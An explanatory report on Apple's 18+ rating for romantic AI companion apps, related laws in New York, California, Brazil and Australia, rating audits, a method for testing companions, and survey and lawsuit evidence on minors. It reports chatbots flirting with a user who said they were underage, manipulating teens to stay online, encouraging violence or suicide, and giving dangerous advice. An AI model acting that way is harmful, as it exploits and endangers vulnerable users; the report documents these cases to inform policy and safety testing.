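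Cook's proposal wouldn't stop a teenager who opens an account with an adult's birthday. California's AB 1043 has much the same gap, because it relies on the age entered at setup.

The free speech dispute depends largely on what an app store resembles. Pitman compared the Texas law to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before a teenager could enter or buy a book. Matt Schruers, the trade group's president, used the same comparison after the Supreme Court's refusal. The state's solicitor general, William Peterson, told the Fifth Circuit that an app store is more like a shopping mall and that the law regulates contracts, regardless of an app's content. American courts are more lenient toward laws that don't single out particular content.

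The consent rule supports Peterson's argument because it applies equally to every app. The duty to assign each app to an age group supports it less, since a developer can hardly do that without considering the app's content. The bookstore comparison is also imperfect, because a bookseller doesn't normally keep a customer's payment details and bill them every month.

In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*). The reasoning wouldn't automatically extend to Apple's whole category, which includes romantic companions that never discuss sex, so a law that covered only sexual apps would be easier to defend. Apple can give those companions an adult rating because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. A state that required the same rating by law might have to defend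 it in court.

Apple is well placed to establish an account holder's age, but only the companion company can change what the character says to a minor.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Most laws that directly regulate AI companions define them more broadly than Apple does. New York's law covers systems that simulate a lasting human relationship, whether romantic or platonic, by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A chatbot that acts as a friendly mentor, never flirts and has a 9+ rating from Apple could fall under both laws.

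New York's law protects adults as well as minors. The company must tell users at the start of an interaction that they aren't talking to a human, but it needn't do this more than once a day. In a continuing conversation, it must repeat the notice at least every three hours. It must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

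SB 243 has similar rules on suicide and self-harm, and companies must publish their procedures. They must disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it has to do the following as well:

- tell the user that they are talking to an AI;
- remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the companion isn't human;
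- take reasonable measures to stop it from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

None of this forbids a chatbot from acting as a 16-year-old's boyfriend. A romantic character that avoided explicit sex could comply with SB 243 and still be rated 18+ by Apple. But SB 243 gives people injured by a violation the right to sue, which Apple's rule doesn't.

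California's legislature also passed a tougher bill, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexually explicit interactions, among other harms. Newsom vetoed it because he feared its broad restrictions would in effect ban minors from using companion chatbots at all.

The federal GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go further than Apple. Its original text would ban AI companions for everyone under 18, even companions designed for friendship or emotional support. Chatbot companies would have to verify every user's age, and a typed birthday wouldn't count. At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that, chatbots would have to disclose that they aren't human. Anyone who designs a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct from minors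 or encourages suicide could face a criminal fine.

Australia has restricted companion chatbots directly since March 2026. Under its codes, services that can produce sexual conversations or material encouraging self-harm must use age checks to keep minors away from them. This duty falls on the companion company and is separate from Apple's duty to check the download.

Brazil's March decree addresses how chatbots influence children. Article 11 applies to chatbots that minors are likely to use. Their makers must make clear to young users that the chatbot is artificial, prevent manipulation of their behaviour, assess the risks to their health and safety, and protect their mental and social development. ANPD must still turn these general duties into detailed rules, so exactly what a company must build is still unclear.

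The decree's other articles suggest what ANPD may object to. Article 9 names excessive notifications and rewards for time spent as incentives to compulsive use. Article 10 includes emotional pressure and obstacles to ending a session among manipulative practices. A companion that begged a 14-year-old not to log off, then sent five messages saying it missed them, would probably fall under both articles, even if it were only a friend and Apple rated the app 9+.

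### What an 18+ companion still has to do

The developer of the romantic companion in the earlier worked example has declared Dating and Relationships, the store page shows 18+, and Apple has confirmed the ages of the app's Australian users. The app is also available in New York, California and Brazil.

If an adult in Buffalo talks to an AI companion from 8 p.m. until midnight, New York law requires the company to tell the user at the start that the companion isn't human, and again by 11 p.m. If the user writes that life isn't worth living, the company's system must recognise this and refer the user to a crisis service. Apple doesn't require the notices or the crisis response for an 18+ rating, but the company must provide both even when the user is an adult.

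In Fresno, California, a 16-year-old has downloaded the same app using an account with an adult's birthday. The company must have its procedure for suicidal thoughts for this user too, and must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The three-hour reminders and the sexual content rules for minors don't apply yet, because the company doesn't know the user's age.

Suppose the teenager then tells the companion about turning 16 and about a maths test in tenth grade. SB 243 leaves unclear whether a company "knows" something that only its chatbot has been told, and a court could well reject a company's claim that it didn't know. From January, AB 1043 will make that claim harder to defend. The operating system will report the teenager as an adult because the birthday it has is false, but a developer that has its own clear and convincing information about a user's age must rely on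 that instead.

Once the company knows that a user is a minor, it must begin the reminders and the sexual content safeguards. SB 243 doesn't require it to close the account or end the romance. But if its terms allow only adults, letting the teenager continue would be hard to defend in a lawsuit.

In Brazil, the company could argue that Article 11 doesn't apply because the app is for adults. The A18 rating and Apple's download check would support that argument, but the decree also covers services that minors are likely to use, even if the developer intended them for adults. If many teenagers used the companion on a website that didn't check ages, the iPhone app's rating would be weak evidence that minors were unlikely to use it. The company would then have to assess the risks to minors and remove manipulative features, or keep minors off the website too.

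## How wrong ratings arise and are caught

Parental limits and Apple's adult checks rely on the app's age rating, which Apple calculates from the developer's own answers. If the developer of a romantic companion wrongly answers no to the new question and declares only infrequent sexual content, the app stays at 13+. A 15-year-old whose limit is 13+ can then download it without an exception from a parent.

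### Why developers give wrong answers

Some wrong answers are honest mistakes, made because Apple's terms are vague or because the employee filling in the form doesn't know the chatbot well. Even large companies describe the same product differently to different stores. In *QwenSafe*, Denipitiyage, Seneviratne and Seneviratne (2026) compared the Australian ratings of Electronic Arts' game The Sims FreePlay on Android and iOS. It was rated R18+ on Android because of simulated gambling and in-game purchases, but 15+ on iOS, where the listed reasons included sexual content, alcohol and tobacco. The two stores ask different questions, so both sets of answers may have been honest.

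Other developers have a financial reason to answer no, because an 18+ rating shrinks an app's audience. The loss is largest for companion apps with many teenage users, which are also the apps where a wrong rating does the most harm.

A developer's answer to Apple's age-rating questions can also become wrong after Apple approves the app. A companion's language model usually runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can replace it or rewrite its instructions without submitting a new version or answering the questions again. A friendly character could become flirtatious while the app kept its 9+ rating.

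Even without such changes, a chatbot's behaviour depends on the user, so a reviewer who asks for help with homework may never see what a lonely teenager sees after an hour of role-play. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user whose chatbot began flirting during role-play and continued with sexual language after the user said they were underage. This single account shows that a user can encounter such behaviour without asking for romance, though not how common it is.

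### What audits have found

The best-known audit of App Store ratings came out in December 2024, before Apple introduced the current scale. Two American child-safety groups, the Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action, had a researcher review as many apps as possible in 24 hours, concentrating on risky categories, according to AppleInsider. The groups flagged more than 200 of the 800 apps, and those flagged had over 550 million downloads in total, Digital Trends reported.

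The flagged apps had ratings for children aged 12 and under, some as low as 4+. They included 25 chat apps with 37 million downloads between them, one of which was an "AI girlfriend app", according to the passage quoted in Movieguide's *Are the ‘Safe’ Apps Your Child Uses Actually ‘Inapproriate’ for Them?*

The audit shows that one person could find many questionable ratings in a day, but its figure of a quarter can't be applied to the whole App Store, because the researcher looked for problem apps. Checking 800 apps in 24 hours also leaves less than two minutes for each, which isn't long enough to find out how a chatbot behaves. The groups applied their own idea of what is suitable for children, so an app for dieting or beauty filters could worry them and still have the rating that Apple's rules required at the time.

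Denipitiyage and colleagues trained an AI model to identify which of Apple's 12 content descriptors applied to an app, based on its screenshots and description. They ran it on 981 popular App Store apps and compared the results with what the developers had declared. The model found at least one undeclared descriptor in 9.37% of the apps (about 92). Of these, 21 had a 4+ rating and 14 had a 9+ rating.

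The true share could be higher, because the model detected on average only 51% of the descriptors that developers had declared and so probably missed many undeclared ones too. It could also be lower, because some of the findings may be false alarms. When the model classified content as strong rather than mild, its label matched the developer's only 27% of the time. The researchers collected the apps in 2023, when the old scale applied and the form had no question about companions.

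This method is particularly weak for romantic chatbots because Apple requires icons, screenshots and previews to be suitable for a 4+ audience, even if the app itself has a higher rating. Screenshots from a developer who follows this rule therefore shouldn't show an erotic companion's messages, so neither a model nor a parent can judge the conversations from them.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications* (Denipitiyage, Silva and colleagues, 2025), looked at games on Google's Play Store. It found 71 possible violations, about 17% of the apps checked. Nine had a "Teacher Approved" badge, which Google gives only after teachers and specialists have rated the app. Google later removed 34.5% of the apps the study's model had identified as violations, compared with 27% of those it had classified correctly. This is weak support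 for the model, because the difference is small and Google may have removed many of the apps for other reasons.

A simpler test is to compare an app's rating with the developer's own age limit. Denipitiyage and colleagues cite research by Xiao on games with loot boxes in the UK, which found apps rated 4+ or 9+ that required users to be 18. They also cite a 2022 report by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which found that the age given for an app often differed between Apple's store, Google's store and the app's terms of service. The Centre complained that neither store was open about how it arrived at its ratings.

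The recent evidence on AI companions consists mostly of examples. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Failing The Kids It Claims To Protect* lists AI Friend and Chatti as rated 4+ and Otherhalf AI as rated 12+. The organisation campaigns against Apple's policies and picked these apps to make its case, so the examples show that such ratings existed but not how common they were.

The same page cites the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, which in January 2026 identified 47 App Store apps that could digitally undress women in photographs. Apple bans such apps at any rating, so their presence in the store is evidence about App Review in general. The watchdog's 2021 investigation, *Broken Promises*, tested whether young teenagers could get into adult apps, which can happen even if every rating is correct.

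Nobody seems to have published a systematic audit of companion apps' ratings for 2025 or 2026. Such an audit would need a list of all the companion apps in the store, a random sample from it and many conversations with each sampled app.

Regulators find some errors too. Brazil's justice ministry raised the ratings of eight social apps in March 2026. Australia's regulator can tell Apple that an app needs a different rating, and the developer then has to correct and resubmit it. But regulators have rarely worked at the scale of an app store. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2012 review, which Denipitiyage and colleagues mention, covered 200 apps and was mostly manual.

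### Grok's companions in an app rated 12+

In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to Grok's iPhone app, then rated 12+. One was Ani, an anime character in a short black dress and fishnet stockings. The American Bazaar, citing NBC News, reported that Ani was programmed to act as a jealous, clingy girlfriend and told users they were in a "crazy in love" relationship. Another, a red panda called Bad Rudi, insulted users and joked about crime.

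9to5Mac's *Grok may be breaking App Store rules with sexualized AI chatbots* suggested that the characters might have broken Apple's ban on objectionable content as well as having the wrong rating. These are separate problems because Apple doesn't allow pornographic content at any rating.

It is unclear whether Apple asked xAI to change the rating. Six months later, when Common Sense Media (2026) tested Grok with accounts for ages 13 to 17, the app was still rated only 13+. That looks like the old rating carried over to Apple's new scale, though xAI could have submitted new answers that led to the same rating.

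Common Sense Media found that Grok's companions could engage in "uncensored erotic roleplay" and that the service sent notifications to bring users back. It tested Grok's website and X account as well as the mobile app, so the findings may not fully apply to the iPhone version.

Apple eventually threatened to remove Grok over the creation of millions of sexualised images, including deepfakes of women and children, according to the OECD's *Apple Threatens Removal of Grok AI App Over Sexualized Deepfake Scandal* (2026). The threat is therefore not evidence that Apple acts on a companion's rating.

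Under the new descriptor, Grok would have been rated 18+ from the day Ani appeared in July 2025, with little room for argument. xAI could have argued under the old questions that sexual content was infrequent across the whole app, since most people use Grok to ask questions.

But xAI would still have filled in the form itself. Apple still has to check developers' answers, although the new question makes a wrong answer easier for Apple to recognise and harder for a developer to excuse.

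### How Apple checks the answers

In its guidelines, Apple tells developers to answer the age rating questions honestly. It warns that a wrong rating could surprise customers or lead to a government inquiry, but the guidelines don't set a specific penalty. Apple told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that it regularly rejects apps whose content doesn't match their rating, as quoted in MacDailyNews' *Digital-safety advocates take aim at Apple’s App Store age ratings* (2024).

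App Review is Apple's main chance to catch a false answer before the public can download the app. Developers have to give reviewers full access, including a demo account if the app needs a login, and describe every new feature specifically. A reviewer can see at once that an app has a "girlfriend" setting, but needs much longer to find out whether a wellness coach chatbot will express romantic love for its users.

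Apple's reviewers examined 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. That averages about 1,040 submissions an hour, around the clock. The pace doesn't seem to have slowed. 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines* quotes Tim Cook in June 2026 as saying "well over 1,000 submissions" an hour. Apple doesn't say how long its reviewers talk to a chatbot, but at this volume they are unlikely to hold dozens of conversations with each one.

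Apple changed two relevant rules in mid-October 2026. *Apple updates App Store rules* (Moon, 2026) presented the changes as a response to apps that create sexual images of people without their consent, but both rules apply more broadly.

Guideline 2.5.19 covers hidden features and what Apple calls bait-and-switch, in which a developer shows App Review one app and turns it into another after approval. A company that submitted a study partner app and later switched on a romantic mode from its server would break this rule. Apple can remove the app and expel the developer from its developer program. The rule fits less well if a routine model update makes the character more affectionate without the company noticing, because nobody would have misled App Review, even though the rating would be just as wrong.

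Guideline 1.2 requires apps with user-generated content to filter objectionable material, let people report it and block abusive users. Apple has now added nonconsensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated images, to what developers must prevent and remove. Developers who lack adequate safeguards, or don't fix violations after a warning, risk removal from the App Store.

The guideline matters for services where users create and share characters. It may also apply to chatbots with no shared content, because Apple says it clarified which types of app the guideline covers. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, says the guideline now includes AI content creation apps. But a language model wrote that summary, and a companion chatbot may not count as a content creation app.

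### What a developer risks

When an app's only problem is a wrong rating, Apple's usual response seems to be getting the rating corrected. In Engadget's *Inappropriate apps rated as safe for young children are prevalent* (2024), a spokesperson said that when a rating doesn't match an app's content, Apple takes "immediate action to ensure the issue is corrected".

MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* quotes Apple's June 2026 wording on content violations. Apple first asks the developer to remove the content and provide a plan for complying in future. Depending on the answer, it may take the app down until the developer fixes the problem. For egregious or repeated violations, Apple can immediately remove the app and expel the developer. It may also expel developers who try to trick the review process, which could include lying about an app's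 romantic companion.

The threat of expulsion should deter an established company, which could lose all its apps at once. It is probably less of a deterrent to somebody who publishes one AI girlfriend app and can open another account under a different name. If Apple only corrects the rating, a dishonest developer keeps the money earned from teenagers before the correction and ends up with the rating an honest developer would have had from the start.

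Apple says that in 2025 it kept over 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers and terminated over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These are large numbers, but they don't show how well Apple checks ratings:

- Apple doesn't say how many of the 150,000 apps had a wrong age rating, or how many were AI companions.
- The figure counts apps that Apple stopped, so it can't show how many unsafe or wrongly rated apps got through.
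- Fraud and abuse can include many things that have nothing to do with ratings, such as payment scams, so the account terminations reveal even less.

It would be more useful to know how many ratings Apple corrected after publication, how it discovered the errors and how long the wrong ratings were displayed. In *Letter to Apple re app age limits*, Ossoff (2026) asked for several related numbers, including how many reports of inaccurate ratings Apple had received in the past year and how many employees work on ratings. He also asked how Apple measures whether the ratings work, and gave it until 21 August 2026 to respond.

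### Testing a companion app's rating

Parents, journalists and developers can test a companion app themselves. The method suggested below is based on Apple's definition but is not an official procedure. Only adults should use it, and they should end a conversation once the character's behaviour is clear instead of prompting it for explicit material.

Start with the written evidence, which may settle the matter in a few minutes:

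1. On the App Store page, note the rating, the descriptors under it, the app's version and the country. Look for words such as "girlfriend", "partner" or "dating" in the description and the list of in-app purchases.
2. Compare the minimum age in the terms of service with the rating. Terms that admit only adults don't fit a 13+ rating.
3. Look at the company's website and advertisements, which may be franker than the store page, and at the app's rating on Google Play.
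4. Search the user reviews for complaints about flirting or sexual messages. *Age Matters* (2026), a study of app reviews, found that users do raise concerns there about content unsuitable for children.

If the company sells a romantic partner, the app needs an 18+ rating whatever happens in a test conversation. If the written evidence is unclear, the tester has to talk to the chatbot. These five kinds of conversation cover most of the ways in which romance is likely to start:

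- ordinary talk about school, work or hobbies;
- a friendly conversation in which the user is lonely and grateful for the company;
- a direct request for the character to be the user's boyfriend or girlfriend;
- a role-play that begins without romance, such as a detective story;
- a return to the same character after a day or two, to see whether it remembers and continues any romance.

An adult account is enough to check an app's rating, because an age limit inside the app doesn't lower the rating. Testing with a teenager's age only shows whether that limit works.

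If the app has many characters, the tester should try the most popular ones and those the app recommends. Each conversation should last at least 20 or 30 messages, because a character that declines romance at first may agree later.

### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a companion becomes romantic in 2% of conversations. A reviewer who held ten conversations would have about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing no romance, and would therefore probably conclude that the character was never romantic.

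In general, if a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of missing it in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives the result for three rates:

| Conversations | Missed if the rate is 2% | Missed if the rate is 5% | Missed if the rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 11% |
| 50 | 36% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 150 | 5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

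If an app's chatbot turns romantic in 2% of conversations, it takes 149 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Regular users reach that number through ordinary use. Someone who has one conversation a day has a 45% chance of seeing it within 30 days, and if the app's users have 100,000 conversations a day, about 2,000 of them will turn romantic.

Real conversations aren't fully independent, especially if the chatbot stores information from earlier ones. Using a fresh account for most conversations helps, but tests of the character's memory need the same account. The rate also depends on what people say to the chatbot.

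Holding 30 conversations of each of the five kinds is better than holding 150 of one kind, because a problem may appear in only one kind. A wellness coach rated 9+ might turn romantic in 10% of role-plays and never in the other kinds of conversation. Its rate across equal numbers of all five kinds would be 2%. A reviewer who tried each kind once would have a 90% chance of missing the problem. Thirty role-plays would have a 96% chance of revealing it, since the chance that none turns romantic is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

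A developer can automate most of this and repeat it after every model update. A parent can't be expected to hold 150 conversations, but ten will usually expose a character that becomes romantic in a fifth of its conversations. If none of the ten becomes romantic, the parent has learned only that romance probably isn't very common. Even after 150 conversations without romance, a rate of up to about 2% remains plausible.

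### What counts as a mismatch

One romantic reply is a reason to test further. The tester should repeat that kind of conversation another 30 times and ask a second person to read the doubtful passages, since "I missed you" can be friendly or romantic depending on the context. The tester can reasonably call the rating a mismatch if the app is rated below 18+ and the character takes a romantic role again in ordinary conversation. Love poems written on request don't count, and romantic roles that the tester tricks the character into taking probably don't either.

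A romantic companion app may also show the correct 18+ rating without listing Dating and Relationships. In that case, the developer may have raised the rating manually and still need to answer Apple's questions. Until the January deadline, a missing descriptor or a rating below 18+ may only mean that the developer hasn't reached the new questions yet, but a rating that is too low is just as unsafe for children whatever the reason.

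Anyone who finds that an app's content doesn't match its rating can report it to Apple through Report a Problem, ideally with the date, the app's version, the character's name and screenshots of the conversation. Apple can check such a report much faster than it can discover, on its own, behaviour that occurs only 2% of the time.

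## Whether 18+ for romantic chatbots is the right line

Apple's descriptor sets the age limit at 18 and applies it to sexual or romantic companions. Apple published no evidence for either choice. Researchers have collected plenty of data on how many minors use companions and dating apps, but much less on harm, and very little that compares romantic companions with platonic ones.

### How many minors use AI companions

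In the autumn of 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, those with an AI friend most often rated the relationship as medium quality, though almost half of those in Australia rated it as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

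Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, got a similar result in 11 countries. More than a third of the adolescents and young adults it surveyed had an AI companion, and most of those who did found the companion easier to confide in than some friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

Both surveys mix minors with adults, and neither figure is for romantic companions. Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of American teenagers comes closer to what Apple's rule covers, because *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) breaks down the survey's 33% figure for social uses. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 18% used companions to practise conversation, 12% for emotional support, 12% for role-play, 9% as a friend and 8% for romantic or flirtatious interactions. Respondents could pick more than one use.

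Eight percent, or about one American teenager in twelve, is a lot of teenagers, but romance was still the least common of the five social uses. Some of the 8% may also have been flirting with a general-purpose chatbot, because the survey counted ChatGPT if a teenager used it as a companion. On the other hand, Apple's rule also affects teenagers who only want a friend but look for one in an app that offers partners.

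Younger children use chatbots too. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Two thirds had used a chatbot. Among those who had used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, ranging from 29% of 9- to 12-year-olds to 48% of 16- and 17-year-olds. A quarter of the children who did this sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. But only 5% of all the children surveyed would turn to a chatbot first with such a problem.

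A second survey, of 1,211 children in the same age range, found that 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, and Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) concludes that age limits don't appear to be working. Only 11% of the teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot", which fits a homework tool better than a romantic partner, so these figures are a poor guide to how many children use chatbots for romance.

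### How many minors use dating apps

Most dating apps require users to be 18, yet every study finds some younger users. The studies disagree widely about how many.

The lowest figure comes from *Dating app use and depression symptoms in adolescents* (Nagata, Domingue and colleagues, 2026), which used data from a long-running American study of brain development. The highest is in Northwestern University's *Teens are using dating apps more than you’d think* (2025), which describes a study that recorded what 149 teenagers typed on their phones for six months, with their parents' permission. The figures in between are an Australian one cited in Hart's *Underage use of adult‑based platforms* (2025), one from a four-country survey cited in *Adolescent Use of Dating Applications*, and one from a survey by the American child-safety organisation Thorn, cited in *Sexual exploitation of children on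 dating platforms* (2024).

| Where the figure appears | Who took part | Used dating apps |
|---|---|---|
| Nagata and colleagues | 11,530 Americans aged 13 to 16, in 2021–2023 | 0.9% |
| Hart | 9,987 people surveyed by the Australian Institute of Criminology | 8.8%, while underage |
| *Adolescent Use of Dating Applications* | Students in Finland, the US, Spain and South Korea | 15%, at least sometimes |
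| *Sexual exploitation of children on dating platforms* | 2,002 Americans aged 9 to 18 | 17% |
| Northwestern University | 149 Americans aged 13 to 18, near New York and Chicago | 23.5% |

Part of the gap is due to age, since the brain study's participants were 15 on average. Part is due to method, because teenagers may not admit in a questionnaire to breaking an app's rules, whereas the phone study didn't rely on their honesty or memory. The phone study also counted Yubo and MeetMe, friend-finding apps that don't require users to be 18. It included only about 35 users among 149 teenagers, too few for a reliable national figure, but it suggests that simply asking teenagers misses many users.

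### Tests by adults posing as teenagers

Several groups have opened accounts posing as teenagers to see what AI companions would say to them. No minors take part, so the tests can show what a chatbot is capable of saying to an account registered to a child, but not how often real children receive such messages or how the messages affect them.

ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, which also produced the 2024 audit of App Store ratings, tested Character.AI in *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025). Their researchers spent 50 hours talking to 50 of its characters through children's accounts and counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296. Another 173 involved emotional manipulation or encouragement to keep using the app. The rest involved violence and self-harm (98), other risks to mental health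 (58) and hate speech (44).

These are campaign groups, and they decided what counted as harmful. Character.AI has since stopped offering minors open-ended chat. Still, the breakdown helps in judging Apple's line by content, because 373 of the 669 interactions (56%) fell outside the sexual category.

Common Sense Media's own tests of Character.AI, Nomi and Replika had similar results. Robb and Mann write that the companions easily produced sexual material, offensive stereotypes and dangerous advice, including, in one case, a recipe for napalm.

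Children themselves report trouble less often. In the 2026 survey, 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 said a chatbot had told or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and 8% said it had happened more than once. Only a third of those affected told a trusted adult. Among teenagers who used companions in 2025, 34% had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, but only 6% felt this way frequently.

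The testers deliberately sought unsuitable replies, which probably explains much of the difference. Another reason, according to Robb and Mann, is that teenagers may not recognise a reply as unsuitable or may be reluctant to report it. For example, a 14-year-old who enjoys flirting with a chatbot might not call the experience uncomfortable.

### Deaths and self-harm in court

The most serious accounts of harm to real minors come from lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleges that a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character drew Sewell into a romantic and sexual relationship, and that Character.AI lacked adequate safeguards when he wrote about suicide.

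Other families' allegations have less to do with romance. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, say that their daughter told a Character.AI chatbot she was suicidal and that the company did nothing to get her help. A Texas family alleges that after their 17-year-old complained about screen time limits, a chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. Robb and Mann cite what appears to be the same case, in which the teenager became isolated and had violent meltdowns.

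Matthew and Maria Raine's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in August 2025, concerns ChatGPT rather than a companion app. It alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their 16-year-old son, Adam, and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

The best-known ruling came in Garcia's case in May 2025. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed, including the claim that the app was a defectively designed product. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the First Amendment. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling isn't evidence that the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

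In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury weighed the evidence in those cases. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing.

Lawsuits can show how a chatbot might contribute to a death, often with transcripts that no survey could obtain. They can't show how common this is, or what would have happened to a distressed teenager without the chatbot. They do show that the allegations don't always involve romance.

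### Loneliness and dependence

Minors who use AI more tend to be lonelier. In the 2026 survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Daily users rated their own happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average, while children who never used AI rated theirs at 8.5. The Gallup survey also found more loneliness among people who used AI as a friend.

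Neither survey can show whether loneliness or heavy chatbot use came first. Lonely children may seek out chatbots, heavy use may make children lonelier, or something else may cause both. Some likely common causes are at home. An international study reported in *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) linked young people's wellbeing more strongly with safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than with online habits.

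Some children also show signs of dependence on AI. A fifth of the children who use it, and 42% of those who use it daily, told Common Sense Media that it would be somewhat or very hard to go without it for a month. But that includes AI for schoolwork, so some of them may rely on it for essays without being emotionally attached to a chatbot.

To separate cause from effect, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a randomised trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice), making nine groups.

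People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, whichever group they were in. This is the trial's most quoted result, but it isn't a randomised one because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use. The types of conversation they did assign had smaller effects. Having personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than choosing their own topics, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, non-personal conversation was associated with greater dependence.

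The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier. It didn't test romantic companions, and no minors took part. The result about non-personal conversations is the most relevant to Apple, because it suggests that people can become dependent on a chatbot without confiding in it or falling in love with it. There doesn't seem to be a comparable trial with teenagers, and assigning some of them a romantic chatbot would be hard to justify ethically.

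### Benefits, and what psychologists advise

Companions seem to help some people. Robb and Mann found that 39% of the teenagers who used companions had applied social skills in real life that they first practised with a companion, most often starting a conversation. The figure was 45% for girls and 34% for boys. Twelve percent used companions partly because they could say things they wouldn't tell friends or family. Most still spent more time with real friends than with companions (80%), and only 6% spent less.

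These are the teenagers' own reports, and someone who says that a chatbot taught them to start conversations might have learned anyway. The experiments are on adults. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The study measured feelings around short sessions over a week at most, so heavy use could still be bad for people over months.

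*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who used Replika. Thirty, or 3%, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from thinking about or attempting suicide. The study had no comparison group and couldn't have included anyone who had died. But the lawsuits have no comparison group either, so it would be inconsistent to take the testimony in them seriously and ignore the students'.

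In its 2025 advisory *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being*, the American Psychological Association asks companies to build boundaries into simulated relationships, for example by reminding young users that they are talking to a machine and directing them to people who can help when they are in distress. It doesn't call for a general ban on AI companions for minors. It warns that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a chatbot's accuracy and motives, and that attachment to an AI character could get in the way of real relationships. It also says that age is not a foolproof marker of maturity.

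Common Sense Media's advice is stricter: nobody under 18 should use AI companions. Robb and Mann write that this stands until companies check ages properly and redesign their products to remove manipulation and emotional dependency. They also encourage companies to develop features for practising conversation or learning a language. So the two organisations agree more about design than their main recommendations suggest.

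### Eighteen as protection from manipulation

The best argument for Apple's line is that a romantic companion gives a company unusual power over someone badly placed to resist it. The character claims to love the user and can ask for more time, more secrets or a paid subscription. Younger teenagers are more trusting, with 27% of those aged 13 and 14 trusting a companion's advice quite a bit or completely, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. If a grown man sent a 14-year-old the messages that testers received, the police would treat it as grooming. It seems unreasonable to wait for a ten-year study before keeping children away from a chatbot that sends such messages.

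This argument is strongest for sexual chatbots and younger teenagers. It doesn't establish that the line belongs at 18, because trust declines gradually with age and nobody has found an age at which people become safe from manipulation. Robb and Mann cite the case of a 19-year-old whom an AI companion encouraged to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and who would have been old enough to use the app under Apple's rating.

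A better reason for choosing 18 is practical. Apple's download checks apply mostly to 18+ apps, so a 14-year-old in Australia could download a romantic companion rated 16+ unless a parent had set a limit. Eighteen is therefore the lowest rating that blocks minors whose parents haven't set limits, even if the psychological evidence doesn't single out that age.

### Harm without romance

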